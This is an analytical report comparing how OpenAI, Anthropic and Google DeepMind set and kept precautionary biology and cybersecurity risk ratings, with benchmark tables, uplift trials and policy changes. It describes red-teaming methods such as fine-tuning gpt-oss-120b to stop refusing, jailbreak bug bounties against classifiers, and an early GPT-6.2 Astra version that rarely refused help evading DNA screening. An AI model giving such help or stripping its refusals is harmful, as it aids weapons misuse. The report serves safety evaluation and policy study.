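OpenAI extended the biology rating to GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). In 2026 it applied the rating to another programming model (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*), a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*) and, in September, a much stronger model (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*).

| Model | Wording of the biology rating | Doubt expressed about biology |
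|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, August 2025 | "we have decided to treat" it as High | "we do not have definitive evidence" |
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | "Like GPT-5, we are treating GPT-5-Codex as High risk" | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "being treated as High capability on biology" | None |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | "continuing to treat" it as High | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "precautionarily treated as High" | Laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" |

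Less than six weeks after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI omitted the caveat about definitive evidence when it described GPT-5-Codex. It reported no new biology tests and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the testing and the reasoning. It also wrote "High risk" instead of "High capability", although the rating concerns capability.

In the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI expressed doubt only about the cybersecurity rating, which was new in February 2026. Neither card contains a finding that the model has High capability in biology, but a reader who saw only one of them could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had established it. OpenAI seems to have explained its uncertainty when it first applied a rating, then dropped the explanation when it carried the rating over.

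The biology scores still left it uncertain whether the models had High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex still did worse than the median expert at fixing published laboratory procedures. GPT-5.4 Thinking did only slightly better than earlier models on TroubleshootingBench. On the tacit knowledge questions, the model passed the expert consensus of 80% only when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

OpenAI kept the word "treating" for the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and used it again when it updated two of them in August.

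### GPT-6 Astra: a finding in one place, a precaution in another

The September 2026 card describes the biology rating both as a finding and as a precaution. In the summary of its Preparedness section, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. In the biology section, it wrote that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies might change this.

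The biology section is a better guide than the summary because it contains the evidence and the reasoning. The summary covers both categories in one sentence, and its word "determined" fits the cybersecurity result, which OpenAI presented as a finding throughout. No laboratory study in the card shows novices succeeding with Astra's help.

OpenAI based the precaution on four tests. Astra's safety training made it refuse many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

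| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above three of the four thresholds. This is a third reason for the rating, after small increases and readiness, and it concerns the present model. It is easier to check than the other two because OpenAI published both the thresholds and the scores.

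Astra passed three out of four tests, but two of those passes are weaker evidence than they appear. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the threshold, and passed only because OpenAI added 16 refusals to its score. OpenAI also thinks that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. On the remaining two tests, Astra is above the threshold on one and below it on the other. These results support a claim that OpenAI cannot rule out High capability, but they fall far short of showing that Astra has it.

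Counting refusals as correct is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it also helps keep the High rating in place. OpenAI trains models it treats as High to refuse more biology questions. More refusals raise the adjusted score, which makes it harder to find the model below the threshold. OpenAI could avoid this by reporting a helpful-only version's scores on the High tests, as it did for Astra on the tests for the Critical threshold.

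On those, OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new, and based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra came closest to the threshold on a test of whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would still package properly, scoring 0.528 against 0.600. It fell much further short on the new tests. For example, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 when predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals.

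OpenAI argued that predicting how mutations affect a human protein, one of the tests, is more constrained than inventing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited Critical capability. That is reasonable evidence against Critical capability, but it does not fully rule it out. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and its scores a lower bound. The framework also counts a model as Critical if it can complete the whole process of making a threat unaided, and the four tests measure only design.

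OpenAI has since added a test closer to that second condition. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that one of the exploratory tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out on its own. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests of High and Critical biological capability, as the Astra card did.

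### Why the rating persists

The simplest explanation is that the models became more capable, which OpenAI had said might happen with updates. On SecureBio's virology test, the score rose from 41.4% for GPT-5 thinking to 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. On World-Class Biology, it rose from 47.6% to 61.6%, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher, at 67.6%. The later scores leave out questions that the models refused, but GPT-5 thinking rarely refused on these tests, so the comparison is fair.

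This growth makes it sensible to keep the safeguards, but it does not explain why OpenAI hardly discussed the rating between September 2025 and March 2026, when the biology scores changed little. The framework's review rules probably explain more of that. A new or updated release needs a fresh review only if it might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. Once OpenAI had a report on High biological risk, it could release the next model under the same rating with little extra work. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI applied the biology safeguards "as described in the GPT-5 system card", which was by then seven months old.

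Removing the rating would take much more work, because OpenAI would have to claim that a model that beats experts on several tests lacks High capability, and defend that claim in public. It would gain little, because it would probably need the same safeguards again for the next model. So OpenAI keeps running the biology tests but has little reason to reconsider the High rating.

Biologists whose legitimate questions the model will not fully answer have the most to gain from a lower rating. OpenAI has reduced the burden on them by training the GPT-5 models in what it calls safe completion. The model answers as much of a dual-use question as it safely can and leaves out the dangerous detail, rather than refusing outright. A mistaken High rating therefore harms them less, which weakens the pressure to correct it.

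By September 2026 the rating had become routine enough that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra did not list it among the seven most important points about the launch. The first point was the model's new Critical rating in cybersecurity.

Safeguards can also work better on some models than on others with the same rating. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The model correctly answered 99% of the harmless prompts.

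SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in the model's biological capability. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help getting around DNA screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had usually refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

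## gpt-oss-120b, August 2025: a finding that High was not reached

On 5 August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or alter the models on their own computers. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking are hosted models, which people can use only through OpenAI's services.

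OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High capability in all three tracked categories. OpenAI then trained versions of it for misuse, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI needed the misuse versions because it cannot add safeguards to a model people have already downloaded, or take it back. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing, and the monitoring and account bans that protect ChatGPT agent do not cover a copy on someone else's computer. Testing only the released model would therefore show very little about what an attacker could do with it. The released model scored zero on written questions about making a biological weapon, but only because it refused to answer.

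### Testing a version trained for misuse

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests they ran at OpenAI. They made three versions of gpt-oss-120b by giving it further training (fine-tuning). They trained the first to stop refusing requests. They trained the second to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology, including at searching the web. The third specialised in attacking computer systems. OpenAI kept all three private.

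The imagined attacker is technically skilled and can collect relevant data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novice described in the High threshold. Assuming a skilled attacker is still sensible because one skilled group could alter the model and pass it on to many novices.

| Test | Expert baseline | Biology version of gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
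|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the five stages of making a weapon | About 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; consensus 80% | Between the two | One point higher | Similar to the best |
| ProtocolQA | Median 42%; consensus 54% | Below both | Lower | Slightly higher |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly higher |
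| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Not compared | Not compared | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

These results are for a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI tested the final version for the model card, and in those tests o3 came first on the tacit knowledge test too. The card also includes an older virology test, on which every model beat the average human score and o3 again scored highest.

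The biology version answered written questions well but was weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI noticed this weakness early and trained the model further on it, but the model still fell short of the experts.

### The argument for the finding

OpenAI used the tests to support two conclusions, one about the model's capability and one about the effect of releasing it. The reasoning can be set out like this:

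1. OpenAI's biology version is about as capable as anything a realistic attacker could make from gpt-oss-120b.
2. The tests track the High threshold, so a model with High capability would reach expert level on them.
3. The biology version does not reach expert level on the tests that matter most, and it is no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had found to be below High.
4. So gpt-oss-120b does not have High capability, even after an attacker has altered it.
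5. Other open models already offer about as much help.
6. So releasing gpt-oss-120b adds little risk.

Premise 1 is fairly well supported. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and the training cut refusals almost to zero without damaging the model's general ability. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at the tacit knowledge questions did not raise its score. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their supporting software simple, so they may have missed some of what the model could do. The finding also has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the weights, and later attackers may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

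The finding depends most on premise 2. The biology version beat the expert baseline on the written questions and the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge, so the finding relies heavily on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI wrote that the model did not yet meet the thresholds on "complex protocol debugging tasks", and that a text-only model is less useful for laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

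It makes sense to give these two tests special weight, because a novice whose experiment has failed needs help finding out why. But the baselines come from scientists with PhDs, so falling short of them doesn't show how much the model could help a novice. The same was true of ChatGPT agent. The scores are good evidence that gpt-oss-120b cannot replace an expert at troubleshooting, but much weaker evidence that it gives novices no meaningful help. The published evidence includes no trial with novices.

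Premise 5, the comparison with other open models, supports only step 6, which concerns how much harm the release would add. It does not support the finding in step 4, because OpenAI defines High capability by comparison with the tools of 2021, when none of these open models existed. If several open models gave novices meaningful help, they would all be High.

The comparison is useful but incomplete evidence about added harm. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 and added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. It did not train any of them for misuse, so the gap between their worst-case versions and that of gpt-oss-120b is probably smaller than the gap in scores, which favours OpenAI's conclusion. However, even the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release "may contribute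 a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

### Whether "below o3" can rule out High capability

In cybersecurity, the comparison with o3 is enough to show that the cybersecurity version of gpt-oss-120b was far below High. OpenAI judged o3 to be far below High, and this version scored lower than o3. No model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

In biology, OpenAI had described o3 as "on the cusp" of High. If gpt-oss-120b is no more capable than o3 in any way that matters to a novice, then

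P(gpt-oss-120b is High) ≤ P(o3 is High)

If gpt-oss-120b is less capable than o3, it is no more likely than o3 to be High, but it could still be High. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that o3 was High could still think the chance was nearly 20% for gpt-oss-120b, especially since the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. The comparison can therefore rule out High capability for gpt-oss-120b only if OpenAI had already ruled it out for o3.

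o3 was a close case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests (METR, 2025). o3 did not beat the baseline on the fourth, ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test was especially important for deciding which models OpenAI would call High.

OpenAI also corrected ProtocolQA during this work, because an earlier version overestimated what models could do. On the corrected test, o3's score fell from just above the median expert's to below it. OpenAI was right to fix the error, but the case for o3 depended heavily on the details of this one test.

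One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined because dropping it would have left "a major gap". Dropping it would also have left o3 above the expert baseline on all three remaining tests in the original set. Since then, o3 has also fallen short on TroubleshootingBench.

### What the outside reviewers said

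METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures, updated an old virology test and reported more clearly when a model had failed because it refused.

METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review therefore supports premise 1 much more than it supports the final rating.

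METR's main unresolved concern was about premise 2. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI listed this request as carried out, but METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. METR therefore could not check whether OpenAI had applied a fixed standard.

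OpenAI also told METR that it decides whether a model is High through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". This is puzzling because version 2 of the Preparedness Framework rates capability separately from safeguards. Wallace and colleagues use the same words about the overall risk of the release, to which safeguards are clearly relevant. If OpenAI also considers safeguards when it rates capability, the rating may depend partly on how well the company could safeguard a High model.

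METR wrote its account under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve it. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of the criteria for High in the draft and published versions of the paper. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

### The standard of proof for open and hosted models

OpenAI published its decisions on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 thinking within the same week.

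| | gpt-oss-120b, worst case | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Biology scores compared with o3 | Slightly lower on most OpenAI tests; similar on SecureBio's | Similar |
| OpenAI's decision | High not reached | Treated as High |
| Trial with novices to settle the matter | None reported | None reported |
| What a High rating would require | Safeguards that a downloaded copy cannot keep | Safeguards already running on ChatGPT agent |

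OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 thinking had High capability, and it had none for gpt-oss-120b either. It treated GPT-5 thinking, a hosted model, as High anyway, but concluded that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, did not reach High.

OpenAI later published thresholds for GPT-6 Astra. The biology version of gpt-oss-120b scored below those for ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, which supports the finding if OpenAI was already using these thresholds in August 2025. But ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking also scored below the thresholds for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, and OpenAI treated both models as High.

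A High rating would probably have blocked the release of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI would have needed safeguards that met its High standard, and its usual safeguards do not work on a copy that an attacker can alter. Wallace and colleagues expected OpenAI to need new methods to keep releasing open models safely once those models reached High.

The cost of caution can legitimately affect the decision. The comparison used for GPT-5 thinking becomes simpler here, because OpenAI cannot update weights after people download them and so has no updates to prepare for. Caution is worthwhile when the chance that the model is High (*q*) exceeds the cost of caution (*c*) divided by the expected harm from releasing a High model with weaker safeguards (*H*):

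q > c / H

For an open model, *c* is much larger because caution means giving up the whole release, so OpenAI should tolerate more doubt. But *H* is also larger because OpenAI cannot stop misuse after the release, which lowers the level of doubt it should tolerate. *H* is smaller if other open models offer the same help. A large *c* can justify a release, but it does not change *q*, so it is no evidence that the model lacks High capability.

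OpenAI has a good defence of its decision. It tested gpt-oss-120b more rigorously than o3, by training it for misuse and inviting outsiders to criticise the method, so it had more reason to trust the result. The model was also weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. Open models have benefits too. OpenAI points to healthcare in places where cost and privacy matter, and says it put no direct training pressure on the model's reasoning, partly so that researchers could study how to monitor it.

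Wallace and colleagues also say they gave more weight to added harm than OpenAI had in previous releases, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. That is reasonable if the alternatives are as capable. They also warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any single large step. In July, OpenAI had given this same concern about small increases as its reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High.

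The burden of proof does seem to have shifted according to how much difficulty the answer would cause, although the documents do not show that OpenAI intended this. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that gpt-oss-120b was probably below High and would add little to the risk from existing open models. OpenAI could have defended the release on those grounds without stating that the model had not reached High.

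### Later evidence

The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* repeats that the misuse versions did worse than o3, but its abstract ends differently. The 2025 abstract ended by saying that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The 2026 abstract says instead that the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" was limited. This is the conclusion that the paper's comparison with other open models best supports.

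Hosted models have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off and found that they beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. This result does not change what gpt-oss-120b can do for a novice. Better hosted models can reduce the harm that gpt-oss-120b adds, but only if attackers can get around those models' safeguards.

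## Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: similar decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made a precautionary designation eight weeks before OpenAI did. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025), said that ruling out the relevant risks was not possible "in the way it was for every previous model".

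OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had the capability, but did not say that it was unable to rule the capability out. Anthropic made both points about Claude Opus 4 in its *System Card* (2025) for that model and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for ASL-3 protections, but it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", so it applied those protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, ASL-2.

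### A written rule for unclear evidence

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force at the time, requires ASL-3 for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

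This is close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology, but Anthropic measures a model's help against the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic imagines an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise. It concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after foreseeable improvements in how people use it. The policy set four requirements:

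- **Threats.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model.
- **Tests.** It needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and had to check that a poor score was not the fault of the test.
- **Elicitation.** It had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful help from the model, including from a version without safety training.
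- **Forecasts.** It had to estimate informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic could not show that the model lacked the capability, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then had to apply ASL-3 and test whether the model needed the next level, ASL-4.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so unclear evidence leads to stronger protection. Anthropic had committed to the rule in advance. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so OpenAI reached the same result in July 2025 by choice.

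Anthropic had introduced the rule in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough below the threshold. It wrote in a footnote that for "a substantial period" it might be unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

The rule still left a lot to judgement. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, but did not need approval from either.

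### A decision that came before the tests

Anthropic began planning the protections before it had the Opus 4 results. Its longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next flagship model the stronger protections whether or not it had established a need for them. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on some tasks used as substitutes for weapons work. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in time and expected to improve them through use.

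OpenAI later used this readiness argument for GPT-5 thinking. Anthropic also had a reason specific to Opus 4, which showed clear improvements in tests and which some outside testers found qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

Anthropic had already planned the protections, so it had less to gain from a favourable result. If a company must delay a launch when it cannot rule out a capability, it has a strong incentive to read unclear scores as evidence that the model lacks that capability. But having safeguards ready also gives a company less reason to do the difficult work of finding out whether it needs them.

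Once Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, its policy required ASL-3. Anthropic's announcement understates this rule by describing the decision as one that the policy "allows", since the company can use a higher standard than it is sure it needs.

### The trial with novices

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a controlled trial of novice uplift. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

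| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic measured uplift as a ratio:

uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

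That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.7, which extends well above 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives roughly 1.1 to 2.6, which is entirely within the acceptable range. This supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently, although the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier and probably weaker version of that model.

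The trial could not have shown that either model posed a significant additional risk by Anthropic's standard. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have produced an uplift of 4, below the upper limit of 5. The trial could therefore only support a claim that a model was safe or leave the matter open.

Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. A written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are substantially weaker than real conditions, where practical skill, access to materials and persistence matter, but Anthropic kept similar limits to be conservative.

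The trial was closer to the capability threshold than OpenAI's quizzes with ChatGPT agent, because Anthropic removed the safeguards and set a longer task. Anthropic wanted a test that resembled the actual threat more closely than a quiz does. It chose the internet as the comparison because that is the easiest alternative to an AI model to access.

Such trials were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison dates from July 2025, the same month OpenAI published its own trial.

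### What the other tests added

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test cannot have the capability, so these tests are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. They are harder to run because they usually need human participants. Most of the tests of Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

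| Test | Level Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |
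| Designing DNA that evades screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one virology task, although that score was its best of five attempts. On questions about biological weapons, it scored far below the rule-in level and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's experts thought it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. These mixed results support Anthropic's conclusion that the capability was neither shown nor ruled out.

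The case for Sonnet 4 is less clear than Anthropic's confidence suggests. The model scored above 0.50 on both virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's instructions called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that this was below the rule-in level, but that does not rule the capability out. The trial and the Deloitte experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, are better evidence. Anthropic had the burden of proof for both models, and it accepted the case for Sonnet 4 even though several tests had not ruled the capability out.

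Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which concerns help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and said it could confidently rule this out. An outside expert who questioned the model for two days thought it unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree, and the model fell clearly short on four of six computational biology tasks. Opus 4 scored about the same as Sonnet 3.7 on creative biology questions, but Anthropic treated this as weak evidence. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. OpenAI had the same concern when it rated ChatGPT agent.

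### Whether Anthropic could remove the protections

Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return it to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy also allowed this, since it covered existing models as well as new ones and permitted ASL-2 for any model far enough below the threshold. To lift the precaution, Anthropic would have had to show that Opus 4 was that far below, which it could not do at launch.

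OpenAI's framework has no comparable way to reverse a precautionary classification. But Anthropic set no deadline for finishing its evaluation and did not say what result would settle the question. It was funding longer studies of how much practical laboratory skill matters, which might have helped settle it.

Anthropic had limited how much the protections would interfere with legitimate use. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop people getting long chains of instructions, not single facts that anyone can look up, and it could exempt vetted organisations. As with OpenAI's safe completion, these limits made it less urgent to find out whether the model needed the protections.

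ASL-3 also requires strong protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic eased this requirement eight days before the launch, when version 2.2 excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to allow than theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change just before it first had to meet the standard.

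### The rule Anthropic later dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer includes the instruction to act as though a model had passed the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts this among the commitments Anthropic will keep whatever its competitors do. Anthropic was still testing its biological weapons classifiers in 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the results of bug bounties run against those classifiers between April and September.

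The precaution has therefore become permanent in practice. Anthropic no longer needs to decide whether a leading model has the capability before it applies the protections, and the new policy does not repeat the earlier suggestion that the protections might be removed. In biology, skipping that decision reduces safety little, because the protections stay in place regardless of the evidence.

The change matters more where Anthropic has no finished set of protections to keep in place. The old rule required a specific standard when the evidence was unclear. Now Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. It also recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. That would keep the burden of proof on developers, but Anthropic says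 it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

Anthropic had already found the old rule difficult to apply to AI research. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It kept this finding but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the old policy required for a model that had crossed the threshold.

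By November, Anthropic had gone further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which the company said it had met its new threshold for automated AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

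The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 counts the threshold as met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. OpenAI had also relied on expectations about future models when it rated GPT-5 thinking, but its threshold covers only what a model can do now, so it had to call the rating a precaution. Anthropic could report a finding because its threshold includes expected progress.

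Anthropic has also taken precautions that the policy does not require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind deals with the same uncertainty by setting alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Each level has an alert threshold low enough that a model should reach it before reaching the level itself.

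In August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 2.5 model that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind reported in the model card that Deep Think had reached the alert for the first critical level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied mitigations but did not report that the model had reached the level itself.

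The alert gives a name to the state that OpenAI's framework leaves without a rating. Suppose that the critical level corresponds to a score of *T* on some test, that the test may understate a model's ability by up to *e*, and that models may gain up to *g* before the next round of testing. The company can then set the alert at

A = T − e − g

A model that scores below the alert threshold *A* should stay below the critical level until the next test. If it scores above *A*, the company has to respond, even though the model may not have reached the critical level. Google DeepMind can therefore report that a model passed the alert threshold without claiming that the model is either dangerous or safe.

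This works only if the company knows roughly where *T* is. No developer has shown which score on a biology test corresponds to real help for a novice, so the size of the safety margin is partly a guess. The company could set the alert so low that every new model triggers it, or so high that it goes off too late.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds serve as alerts, much like Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI leaves the next step to its Safety Advisory Group's judgement. At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to an assessment of how close the model is to the critical level, and then to a response plan. Anthropic's old rule was the strictest of the three because it specified the full set of protections that would follow, while Google DeepMind decides what its plan contains.

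An alert should also be easier to withdraw than a High rating, because a better test could place the model back below the alert threshold. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for these weapons. This finding does not cancel the earlier alert for Deep Think, because the company had not found that Deep Think reached the critical level either, and a model can be above the alert threshold but still below the critical level.

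The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic described Opus 4 in almost exactly these terms, and it is reasonable to infer that they also apply to ChatGPT agent.

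## GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: which duties a precautionary rating brings

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and repairs software over long tasks. It was already treating its recent models as High in biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but was taking precautions "because we cannot rule out the possibility". It had also said that it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, but not that it could not rule out High capability.

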